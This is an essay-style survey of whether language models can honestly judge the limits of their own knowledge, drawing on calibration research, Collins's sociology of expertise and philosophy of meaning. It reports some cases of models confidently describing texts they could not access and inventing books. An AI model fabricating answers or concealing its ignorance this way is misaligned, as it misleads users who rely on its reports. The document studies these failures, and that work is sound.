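# Does a language model need understanding to say that a question is outside its area?

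## What the dispute is about

Self-assessment means judging what one knows or can do, and then speaking or acting on that judgement. Suppose a historian asks a physicist whether a medieval land charter is genuine, and the physicist replies, "Sorry, that's outside my area." The historian then types the same question to a chatbot and gets the same reply. The physicist's answer is easy to explain, because physicists know roughly what they have studied and charters were not part of it. The chatbot's answer is much harder to explain, and philosophers, sociologists, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about it, partly over the facts and partly over what words mean.

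### Where the sentence comes from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that learns from text. Developers train the model in two stages, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey of the philosophical debates. During pretraining, the network processes a huge body of text, often trillions of words. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After enough of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Given "I work on superconductors, so I'm afraid medieval charters are", it will rate "outside my area" as a likely continuation, because people have written many similar sentences.

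The result is good at continuing text but bad at holding a conversation, so developers train it further, first on sample exchanges and then on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe pretraining as teaching the model to simulate many characters, and post-training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. Developers also want this character to admit doubt. OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave includes the rule "Express uncertainty", according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

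A model can learn to say "that's outside my area" from its training text and from human raters, but neither source guarantees that the statement will be true. The people who wrote it in the training text were describing their own limits. A physicist may know nothing about charters, but a model trained on a lot of scholarship about them may know quite a lot. If it does and still gives the physicist's reply, the reply is false, because the model has only learned what that kind of speaker would say. Human raters can reward modest replies, but they cannot see what the model knew when it gave them.

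### The two views

On the understanding-required view, a model cannot properly say that a question is outside its area unless it understands what it is saying. The argument is that a speaker making this judgement has to grasp what the question is about, have some idea of the limits of their knowledge, and see that the question falls outside them. A system that outputs the words without doing any of this is like an answering machine that says "I'm not at home" whether or not anyone is in.

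Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that models have no internal monitor for uncertainty or likely error and so cannot realise that they do not know something. They write that when a model outputs "I'm not sure", the words are "linguistic constructions, not internal confidence signals". Harry Collins's argument that models do not assess their own expertise is on the same side, as is the argument that a model's "I don't know" has no meaning.

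The text-patterns view holds that regularities learned from training text are enough to produce the same behaviour. The text contains many examples of people saying that a question is beyond their competence, and the questions a model gets wrong tend to share features, such as obscure names or very recent dates. A network that learns which features go with failure, and which replies suit them, could decline the right questions. Some supporters of this view would add that people work in a similar way. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models both rely on pattern matching for everyday causal reasoning, because it suits open-ended problems better than an abstract model does.

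Training on next-token prediction does not show that the first view is right. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to argue that, because developers train language models to predict the next token, the models only predict tokens and so cannot be judging anything. This argument leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and it confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. However, the possibility that a network learned to track its own knowledge is not evidence that it did.

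The two views also contradict each other less often than their supporters think, because the first is about saying something properly and the second is about producing the same behaviour. Someone who believes understanding requires consciousness could accept both.

### Four ways to read "a model cannot say this"

A person who claims that a model cannot say a question is outside its area may be denying any of four things:

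1. The model can produce the sentence.
2. The model produces the sentence when it is true, and not when it is false.
3. The model produces the sentence because an internal state tracks what the model knows.
4. The model understands the sentence and means it.

Models clearly meet Level 1. They abstain (decline to answer) often enough that researchers classify how they do it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 abstentions. The model cited effort or time in 59% of them (e.g. "This is taking too long"), difficulty in 23% ("beyond my capacity"), a contradiction in its reasoning in 14%, and too many cases to check in 5%. These categories describe only wording. A model that writes "given the time constraints" may have stopped for a different reason, so counting phrases cannot show what produced them.

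Everyday complaints about chatbots belong at level 2. *Doctor Fry's test* describes an informal experiment using a 1977 biography of an English headmaster, which had a print run of 2,000 and had apparently never been digitised. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was asked what it made of the biographer's description of the headmaster's cricket. At every reasoning setting it commented confidently on a text it could not access, and at the highest it judged the description "slightly generous". When the question was repeated with a request for epistemic humility, the model admitted its lack of access at only one setting. One question about one book cannot show how often such failures happen, but it does show that a model able to produce the sentence may not produce it when it is called for. As *Doctor Fry's test* points out, the result leaves open whether the model failed to recognise its ignorance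 or had learned in training to hide it.

To measure level 2 in general, researchers use a model's confidence, its estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways to measure confidence. A researcher can ask the model to state it in words ("I'm 70% sure") or infer it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, such as options A to D in a multiple-choice question. The two measures can differ, and studies consistently find that the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than the stated figures do.

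A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this by grouping answers by confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps. But a model that gets 60% of questions right and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help in choosing which questions to decline. For that it needs what Steyvers and Peters call metacognitive sensitivity, meaning higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The early OpenAI model GPT-3.5 was overconfident overall, but in one test a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time.

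Level 3 concerns what causes a model to say that a question is outside its area. A model could be right to decline without any internal state that tracks its knowledge. For example, post-training might teach a model to decline every question about charters, and the model might happen to be bad at charters. Its refusals would all be true. But if developers then taught it everything about charters and left the habit in place, it would still refuse, whereas the physicist would stop refusing after a few years of retraining as a historian.

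The physicist is showing metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking or knowledge and using the result to guide behaviour. Researchers can test for each of these two parts. Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with grammar. To find out whether a model represents a subject as singular or plural, researchers first train a simple classifier to read this from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Researchers then alter the activations, which is called steering, and see whether the model starts choosing the wrong verb forms. The same two steps would work for self-assessment. Researchers would look for a pattern that separates the questions a model can answer from those it cannot, then change the pattern and see whether the model switches between answering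 and declining.

Sceptics can disagree about what a model lacks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that there is any internal signal. In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) is willing to credit chatbots with knowledge because they give correct answers, but denies that they base what they say on it. An experiment that found a signal with no effect on behaviour would count against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' position but be consistent with Broersen's.

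Introspection, a stricter idea still, means learning about one's own internal states by a route that outside observers lack. A model could track its own ignorance without introspection if it only noticed that a question looked hard, because anyone else reading the question could notice that too. Steyvers and Peters mention evidence that models predict their own behaviour better than they predict that of other models, which some researchers take as a sign of privileged access.

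Much of the dispute comes from people arguing about different things. Showing that a model declines most of the questions it would have got wrong answers the complaint that it makes up answers, but not the objection that it means nothing by its words. A chatbot's failure on a question about a headmaster's cricket is also poor evidence that it never understands anything, since people often talk confidently about books they haven't read.

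### What "understanding" may mean

Level 4 is harder to define because "understand" has several uses. Chen, Grimm and colleagues sort these uses in *Machine understanding* without choosing among them.

Understanding can mean a conscious grasp, where it feels like something to see that a question is beyond you. If that is required, no record of correct refusals could show that a model has it, because, as Chen and colleagues note, there is no widely accepted way to measure subjective experience.

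On another view, understanding requires a connection between words and the world. A system that has only processed text may have learned which words go with "strawberry" without any link to the fruit. This worry applies differently to self-assessment, because "that's outside my area" is about the speaker's own knowledge, and whatever knowledge a model has is stored in the same network that produces the sentence. Whether that knowledge influences the sentence is the level 3 question again.

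In a different tradition, which Chen and colleagues trace to Wittgenstein, understanding is an ability. Someone understands the phrase "outside my area" if they can use it appropriately across many contexts, including unfamiliar ones. On this view, good enough performance at level 2 more or less is understanding, and there is no further fact to look for.

Finally, understanding may depend on belonging to a community of speakers. Millière and Buckner report one argument for this in the models' favour. A person who knows almost nothing about Napoleon can still refer to him through a chain of earlier speakers, and a model trained on those speakers' words might be able to do the same. Collins and Thorne (2026), however, argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that expertise comes from living and talking among experts, which text alone does not provide.

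Chen and colleagues add a further possibility, that understanding consists in having the right internal structure. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION calculates d = ½gt², ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. LOOK-UP understands falling objects better if test scores constitute understanding, but someone who treats scores only as evidence of understanding may prefer EQUATION, which captures how distance depends on time and can handle times that are not in the table. Similarly, a model could decline questions from a learned list of topics it handles badly, or it could work out for each question whether it has what it needs to answer. The list might well score higher on a test of familiar topics.

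### What "pattern matching" may mean

"Pattern matching", the phrase the other side favours, is no clearer. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, complain that researchers usually discuss it without defining it, so nobody can say which behaviours count.

In its narrowest sense it means copying: the model has seen similar questions followed by "I'm not an expert on that", and it reproduces the phrase. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) suggests something similar, that apparent reasoning may be the retrieval of responses seen in training, triggered by surface features of the prompt. Pure copying no longer holds up as a general account of language models. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models in plain English. The rules went against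 common patterns in ordinary text, and the prompts contained no example outputs. They collected 50 outputs per model for each rule. For every rule at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules most models did. None of the models was near the current frontier. They present this as proof that some abstraction from meaning takes place, and explicitly not as evidence of human-like understanding.

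In its broadest sense, pattern matching covers any computation a network has learned from text. Zimmerman and colleagues concede that practically everything a model does is pattern matching if patterns at every level of abstraction count. The text-patterns view then becomes very hard to refute, but it no longer conflicts with level 3, because an internal state that accurately tracked what a model knows would itself be a pattern learned in training.

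The versions worth testing lie between these two. Chang and colleagues give an exact one, in which two fragments of input are equivalent if swapping one for the other has left the result unchanged in at least *k* of the contexts the learner has observed, and has never changed it. Pattern matching, in their definition, is whatever a learner can do by swapping equivalent fragments until it reaches a case it has already seen. When they trained small networks on artificial tasks designed to allow no other method, accuracy on inputs that such swaps could not reach stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. Millière and Buckner describe a looser version, in which models succeed on cases sufficiently similar to their training examples and become unreliable elsewhere. If this applies to self-assessment, a model should judge well when to decline the kinds of question its post-training covered, and badly with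 others, which might include questions about the wording of an undigitised biography from 1977.

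## Harry Collins's argument that models do not assess their own expertise

Harry Collins is a sociologist of science who spent 45 years among the physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space-time. He learned their way of talking so well that he twice passed a test in which he had to answer questions as if he were one of them. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins admits that he has not kept up with the latest technical work on artificial intelligence and "wouldn't have a hope" of passing the same test in that field. This is a sincere human case of saying "that's outside my area". He reached this judgment by comparing his decades with the physicists to a month at a computing laboratory and a few conversations with specialists.

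Collins and several colleagues argue that language models do nothing of the kind. People, Collins and Thorne write, "reflexively assess their own expertise before issuing knowledge claims", and models do not. The argument runs through several papers and has four steps:

1. Knowledge belongs to groups, and individuals have it because they are members.
2. People become members through socialisation, which means living, talking and working with those who already belong. Along with the group's knowledge they acquire a sense of what is true and of where their own knowledge stops.
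3. Language models learn from written text, without that structured upbringing.
4. Models therefore lack what people use to judge their own expertise, and they make claims without judging it.

### Why an upbringing should matter

Collins argues that knowledge belongs to groups, which sounds odd because it feels as if knowledge is in our heads. A person takes on a group's knowledge the way a thermometer takes on the temperature of its surroundings. Collins's usual example is language. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, an essay for general readers, he points out that nobody spoke English before there were groups of English speakers, and that no individual controls how English develops.

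Collins pictures society as a fractal, a shape whose parts resemble the whole, like a cauliflower with florets inside florets. The largest group is the society itself, whose members share a native language and a basic moral code. It contains smaller groups such as footballers, Christians and scientists. The scientists include physicists, and the physicists include gravitational-wave specialists. People join a group at any level by immersion, and much of what they absorb is tacit knowledge, which they use without having put it into words. Shoelace wearers are not a group in this sense, because anyone can pretend to be one by lying about their shoes, whereas pretending to be a physicist in front of physicists is hard.

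Other critics of language models start from a similar premise. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) follows Wittgenstein in saying that infants acquire language by interacting with a community and the world they share with that community. Collins adds a claim about the order in which people learn. He divides socialisation into three stages. At home, children learn to speak and pick up moral concepts. At school, they learn to write and meet their first technical ideas. In higher education or an apprenticeship, they acquire a specialist language and its skills. A language model has no equivalent of the first stage and joins most of the way through the second, when it begins to process text.

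Collins thinks missing the first stage matters because that is where people learn what truth is. A parent calls a rattle a rattle every time. If the parent called it a dummy on Tuesday and a dog on Wednesday, the child would never learn to name things and might never form the idea that some descriptions are correct. Collins says he is speculating here. He also compares families to small research teams, since both work by shutting out most of the world's opinions, whereas a model trained on the internet gets everyone's at once.

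Collins argues that making a model conscious would not make up for its bad upbringing. He imagines a newborn baby who can miraculously read and whose only introduction to the world is the internet. The baby is conscious, but without guidance about what to read, it would, like a model, form no stable picture of the world. His position on consciousness sets him apart from others who think models lack something essential.

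Collins illustrates the result with an example in which he asked ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books as his. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered versions of books by other people. The answer presented these in the same style as the real ones.

In June 2026 Collins, Thorne, Paul Newbury and Rob Evans published a longer list of such problems in *AI & Society*. They identify 13 kinds of failure and class three of them as failures of reflexivity, meaning failures to examine one's own position before speaking. They also introduce two terms, which Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) explains. A "classroom sensibility" is what people learn early in life about whether information is reliable, when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. Models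 lack this and instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for doing so.

The confident verdicts on an undigitised biography showed that the tendency is real, but models do sometimes abstain. A rival explanation, which needs no theory of upbringing, is that developers score models in ways that reward guessing.

After pretraining, developers train models to behave better. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation, with programmers and raters acting as late substitutes for parents. He would presumably say the same of a model that had learned from raters to admit doubt, since the raters, rather than the model, judged when doubt was appropriate. This is plausible if the model has only learned a list of topics to avoid, but less so if training on some topics leads it to decline correctly on others that no rater considered.

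The weakest step in Collins's argument is the last, which infers what models fail to do from how they learn. Even if people learn their limits through socialisation, that may not be the only way to learn them. Collins therefore has to show that judging the limits of one's expertise depends on something that written text leaves out. His best material for this comes from his studies of scientists.

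### What the physicists knew about a fringe paper

One of these studies concerns an early type of gas laser. Many scientists who tried to build it from circuit diagrams put a heavy capacitor on the bench, the natural place for it, and their lasers did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied the group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, which was essential because short wires have low inductance. Builders could copy this without knowing why it mattered, and the explanation only appeared in the literature later.

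Collins and Thorne use the laser to show how tacit knowledge becomes explicit over time, but the example is also relevant to self-assessment. The circuit diagram looked complete, so a builder with only the diagram couldn't tell that anything was missing. A system that learns only from documents could have the same problem, particularly with recent research that experts are still discussing and have written little about.

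The case that Collins and Thorne discuss at most length involves a paper attacking the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors. A physics professor had written it, and one reader remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." Collins sent it to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists and asked whether they would follow it up. They would not. From their answers and his own knowledge of the field he compiled eight reasons:

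1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style was wrong, in ways that are hard to spell out.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by the same author.
6. The author had little record of scientific accomplishment.
7. The journal and the paper were "incestuous", with the same names among the authors and the citations.
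8. It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and such attacks are past their sell-by date.

Collins supplied the first reason, and the physicists reported the rest. He and Thorne treat all the reasons as tacit, with a partial exception for the seventh. Someone could turn the seventh into a score for self-citation, but it would be hard to say what score is too high. Collins and Thorne joke that their own paper, which constantly cites Collins, might fail.

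"All tacit" seems too strong, because anyone can look up whether an author has accomplished much, and the written record of physics contains plenty of evidence about which journals physicists ignore. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" in written sources. They answer that physicists would not want statistics to replace their judgement, because a new idea always has poor statistics at first. The physicists who rejected the paper knew this, and one mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein".

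The case is about judging someone else's expertise, but the reasons that begin "never heard of" also depend on self-assessment. For example, I have never heard of most Belgian dentists, but I know too little about dentistry in Belgium for that to be evidence of whether they are any good.

A gravitational-wave physicist who has never heard of an author can infer that the author's work is probably not worth their time, but only because the physicist knows the field well enough to have heard of nearly everyone who matters in it. The sociology of physics can't settle whether a language model has anything that could serve the same purpose as never having heard of someone, because that is a question about the model's internal workings.

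### The Monty Hall tests

Collins and Thorne also tested models directly, using variations on the famous Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch to door B. The contestant should accept, because door A still has its original 1/3 chance of hiding the car, which leaves door B with a 2/3 chance.

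In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still advised switching, although the contestant could see what was behind each door. Later versions of ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins then invented a puzzle with ordinary doors in which the goats defecated on their way in, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne suggest that the models had absorbed online discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or that developers had inserted a correction by hand. They concede that ChatGPT's success with Collins's puzzle "remains a puzzle".

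In the last week of April 2025, 20 models were given a variation of the Monty Hall problem intended to be one that nobody had discussed. In it, survivors of an apocalypse play the game with a car and two goats. The contestant has chosen box A, the host has shown a goat in box C, and the contestant must decide whether to switch to box B. All 20 models advised switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Several mentioned the apocalypse only in passing or to dismiss it, and Claude answered that "the math remains the same".

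Collins and Thorne received 14 replies from human respondents and excluded four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they got stuck disputing the original solution. The other ten all said that a goat might now be worth more than a car, since it provides milk and meat and there may be no petrol. If the goat is the prize, the contestant should stay with box A, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one.

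The contrast is striking, but the test was small and the two groups did not face quite the same task. Collins and Thorne explained the standard puzzle and its solution to the people before asking the new question, which may well have prompted them to look for a twist. Half of the 20 models were versions of ChatGPT or Gemini, so they were not 20 independent cases. The people also did worse than the models on the probability, with two of the ten putting the chances at 50:50. Neither group was scored on whether it recognised the limits of its own answer, so the test measures whether they missed the point of a question more than whether they could assess themselves.

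Models can fail on questions that look very familiar. Collins and Thorne cite an example from Nikhil Anand, who told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope and asked for the probability that the cat would be alive a day later. It answered 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing, because the large amount of text about the original problem outweighs the details of the new one. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem in tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, in which newer models solve many standard problems but make mistakes after simple changes. A model that judged its competence by how familiar a question looked would be most confident in these cases.

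### What would count against the argument

Collins and Thorne make a narrower claim than their examples might suggest. They say that models are "at worst" very convincing zombies, which appear intelligent without any human-like understanding. They allow that models may actually understand, but are "not inclined to explore" the question. They also accept that statistics drawn from text can reproduce expertise once experts have settled a matter. When they asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, every model correctly answered no. They also think the limits may not be permanent. A model that could join an expert group's conversations might learn some of what Collins learned from the physicists, if its exposure had the right structure.

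They claim that models don't assess their own expertise, as they should before saying "that's outside my area". This claim is about levels 2 and 3 and ought to be testable. It doesn't concern level 4, which is whether a model understands the sentence.

Their explanation is hard to test because it fits almost any result. They predicted that models would answer the apocalypse puzzle correctly within a year or two of publication, because people would by then have written about it, or sooner if developers intervened. If a current model recommends keeping the goat, the result therefore confirms their forecast, and if it still recommends switching, the result confirms their view that models fail on new problems. Someone who thinks models have become better at reasoning would also expect the correct answer, so repeating the published question cannot show which explanation is right.

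Collins faced a version of this objection in 2024, when a referee reported that a newer ChatGPT no longer invented books for him. He replied that the developers might just have added a program to check titles against a list, which would not prevent other fabrications. If they had found a deeper solution, he wanted to know how it worked. He thinks critics should say that machines will "never" do one thing without first doing another, because if the critics are wrong, everyone learns something. That policy is reasonable, but it only works if the critics say in advance what would prove them wrong.

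Researchers could test this by writing a large set of puzzles, keeping them off the internet and giving them to successive generations of models. If improvement comes mainly from people discussing particular puzzles, scores should rise on published puzzles and stay roughly flat on the private ones. If the private scores rose as well, Collins and Thorne could still say that people had written more about trick questions in general. But that explanation would include learning a general skill from text, which is what their opponents say is happening. Collins and Thorne accept that better architecture, scale and training can improve models, and claim only that written discussion explains one class of apparent improvements. ChatGPT's success with the goat droppings is a single case of the kind of evidence that would count against them.

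The equivalent evidence for self-assessment would be a model that declined the right questions in a field where nobody had written about what models get wrong and no rater had corrected the model.

### The mathematics of 2026

Collins and Thorne predict that models will fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that the written record doesn't discuss, and that models match PhD students at searching the literature but not at original thought. Two mathematical results have already tested this prediction. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, work with Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample,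 in three or more dimensions, to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

Nobody could have found these answers by searching the literature, so the comparison with a good librarian no longer works. The more careful claim, about new kinds of questions, holds for now, because mathematicians had discussed both conjectures for decades and the models added only the answers.

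Collins replies in an essay published days after OpenAI reported a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. He says computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, as in chess, protein folding and mathematical problems. Some of these discoveries may be beyond any human. He thinks frontier science is different because scientists must first decide what to look for and what counts as a result. He recalls that in the 1980s people said a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but its data already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the data from the noise.

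The distinction is sensible, and mathematics is a fair example of a closed space, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. Collins and Thorne had made a similar exception for "hypernormal" sciences such as molecular biology, in which researchers no longer disagree about methods. But they add that if computers contribute new knowledge in a field, the field *must* be close to hypernormal. By that reasoning, no success by computers could count against the theory. The theory needs a way to identify closed fields before computers succeed in them.

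Even so, the results in mathematics provide little evidence about whether models can judge their own limits. A model can try many approaches to a conjecture and keep the one that works, because a proof or a counterexample can be checked. It doesn't need to know beforehand which problems it can solve. To learn whether it does know, researchers would need its predictions for the problems it failed to solve as well as for those it solved. Someone can also judge their limits accurately without being good at mathematics, as a schoolchild would by saying "I can't do that" about every one of Erdős's problems.

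There is some evidence that current methods of getting models to examine their own work fall short as self-assessment. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) gave eight models an open-ended task, then had them reflect on their answers and try again. Average pass rates rose from between 13% and 28% at the first attempt to between 31% and 52% after reflection. But the models often repeated a kind of failure they had already made, and none of the reflection strategies stopped this across all eight.

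## The argument that a model's "I don't know" has no meaning

Collins objects that models make claims without first judging whether they have the expertise. Some philosophers deny that models make claims at all. A physicist who says "that's outside my area" makes a claim that may be true or false. If the same words from a chatbot have no meaning, they are not a self-assessment, good or bad.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for this from two premises:

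1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.

If both are true, nothing a chatbot outputs means anything, and that includes "I don't know".

### Whether words need a speaker's intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman called Sita who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes she has seen an animal, but everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat. They think most people would judge her statement false. If her listeners and surroundings determined what "bat" meant, her statement would be true, so her own intention must help determine the meaning.

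They then extend the point to all words. A string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and only convention ties it to its English meaning. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean a car's luggage space in Britain, so a speaker must be following one set of conventions or the other. The speaker's intention doesn't have to be conscious. If Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the sports equipment, and the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she has the required intention.

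The sentence "That's outside my area" is ambiguous in several ways. A plumber who says it may mean that the house is too far away, while a physicist means that the subject is unfamiliar. "That" could refer to a whole question or to one part of it. When a chatbot says it, "my" could refer to the network or to the Assistant character that the network plays. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a human speaker's intentions settle these questions, but the questions have no answer when the speaker is a chatbot.

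Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise, for people as well as machines. They point to mistakes such as slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. The answer is false and loses the point, although the contestant never intended to talk about rats. Or suppose a doctor accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child. If the nurse then tests a patient, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

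In Stone and Stojnić's account, a word carries its conventional meaning whenever someone produces it. An automatic process in the brain selects the word, and it sometimes picks the wrong one. The account can also explain Sita's mistake, because her brain selected the word for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have more trouble explaining the quiz, because the concept behind "rats" was the speaker's concept of cats.

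Stone and Stojnić also think that rules of language, not the speaker's intentions, determine what words like "she" and "that" refer to. They cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers take "her" to refer to Reagan, and so to be a mistake, even when the speaker obviously means Thatcher. If the rules are this strict, they may also determine what "that" refers to when a chatbot declines a question.

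However, Stone and Stojnić claim only that the sentence has a meaning and can be true or false. They set aside whether the chatbot means anything by it. On their view, a chatbot could output a true sentence about its own limits without asserting it.

### Whether models have intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even unconscious intentions. Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens according to how often sequences of characters occur, and the tokens don't always match units of meaning. The software gives "bat" the same number whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. The same type of network can learn from brain scans or protein data, so a model cannot tell that its numbers stand for language. Since developers train the model to predict tokens, any beliefs it had would be about which tokens go together.

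People who make this argument also point to the randomness in how chatbots choose words. A person's choice of phrasing usually doesn't change what they mean, but a chatbot's random choice can lead to contradictory answers. If a chatbot declines a question six times out of ten and answers it the rest of the time, it's hard to see "I don't know" as reporting a settled judgement. But people near the edge of their expertise also waver, and how often the model declines might depend on how much it knows.

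The point about "bat" holds only at the start of processing. Stone and Stojnić explain that the network then combines each token with information from the words around it, so "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" gets a different internal representation from "racket" near "din" and "banging". There is strong evidence that models distinguish fine shades of meaning in this way. This undermines one argument for the second premise, though Stone and Stojnić still accept the premise. They doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, because training rewards text that raters like, whatever it conveys.

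The second premise may be weaker than Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow when a sentence is about the model's own knowledge. They describe an implicit belief as a set of internal units whose properties vary systematically with the thing they represent, and an implicit intention as a connection from such units to behaviour. If researchers found a state inside a model that varied with whether it could answer a question, and showed that this state caused it to output "I don't know", that would meet most of their description. They could reply that the state only tracks statistics about tokens. But whether a model can answer a question is a fact about the model, so its lack of contact with bats and boots matters less here.

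### The octopus and the community's use of words

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had reached a similar conclusion in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by asking what anyone could learn from text alone. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it gets good at predicting what one speaker, B, will send next. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker, A, says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus never learned what the messages meant, because meaning connects words to things outside language and the octopus had only the words.

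Suppose B is a botanist who often replies "no idea, that's outside my area" to questions about engines. The octopus would learn to send the same reply. But it would be reporting B's limits, and would keep doing so even if it had learned a lot about engines from A. When A asks about the bear, "I don't know" would be the right answer for the octopus, but B might never have said it about bears.

Still, the octopus could get some information about its own ignorance without seeing a bear, by registering when it has no good prediction of what B would send. If it learned to reply "I don't know" in those cases, its replies would track its own limits. Bender and Koller could still deny that it knew what "know" meant.

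Philosophers called externalists reply that the octopus needs less contact with the world than Bender and Koller suppose. They hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head, such as how a community has used it, which is why people can refer to Napoleon while knowing almost nothing about him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this view to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They argue that models are trained on text whose history may link it to the world. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats the claim to her teacher. Her claim is false, since Gödel proved it, but it is still a claim about Peano.

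Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy succeeds only because she intends to use the name as the website did. In an example they take from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that such an intention might be necessary, but think it could be very slight, perhaps just an intention to belong to the language community. They see no clear argument that models can't have such an intention.

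Even if the externalist reply is correct, it helps much less with self-assessment than with names. It explains how Lucy can refer to Peano while being completely wrong about him. A model might likewise refer to its own area of knowledge while being completely wrong about where that area ends.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald offer a related defence, comparing models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree, but say the photocopy is meaningful because the machine preserves what Carson meant, and that models don't preserve meaning in this way. Even if they did, a faithfully copied "that's outside my area" would be about the physicist who first wrote it, not the model, just as "my" in a photocopied diary refers to the diarist.

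### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument of this type in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside send in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and sends back other characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the conversation. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since the man does everything that a computer running the program would do.

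According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would then contain two systems. If someone asked him in English whether he knew Chinese, he would say no, but the rules would have him answer yes to the same question in Chinese.

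Suppose the man is an expert on medieval charters, but the rulebook doesn't cover them. Someone passes in a question about a charter, and he passes out characters that mean "that's outside my area". This is false of the man, who can't read it, but true of the room. The sentence is evidently not about him, so the systems reply is right that his failure to understand it can't settle whether it is a proper self-assessment. But it doesn't follow that the room understands the sentence, because a sign on the door reading "No questions about charters" would be just as accurate.

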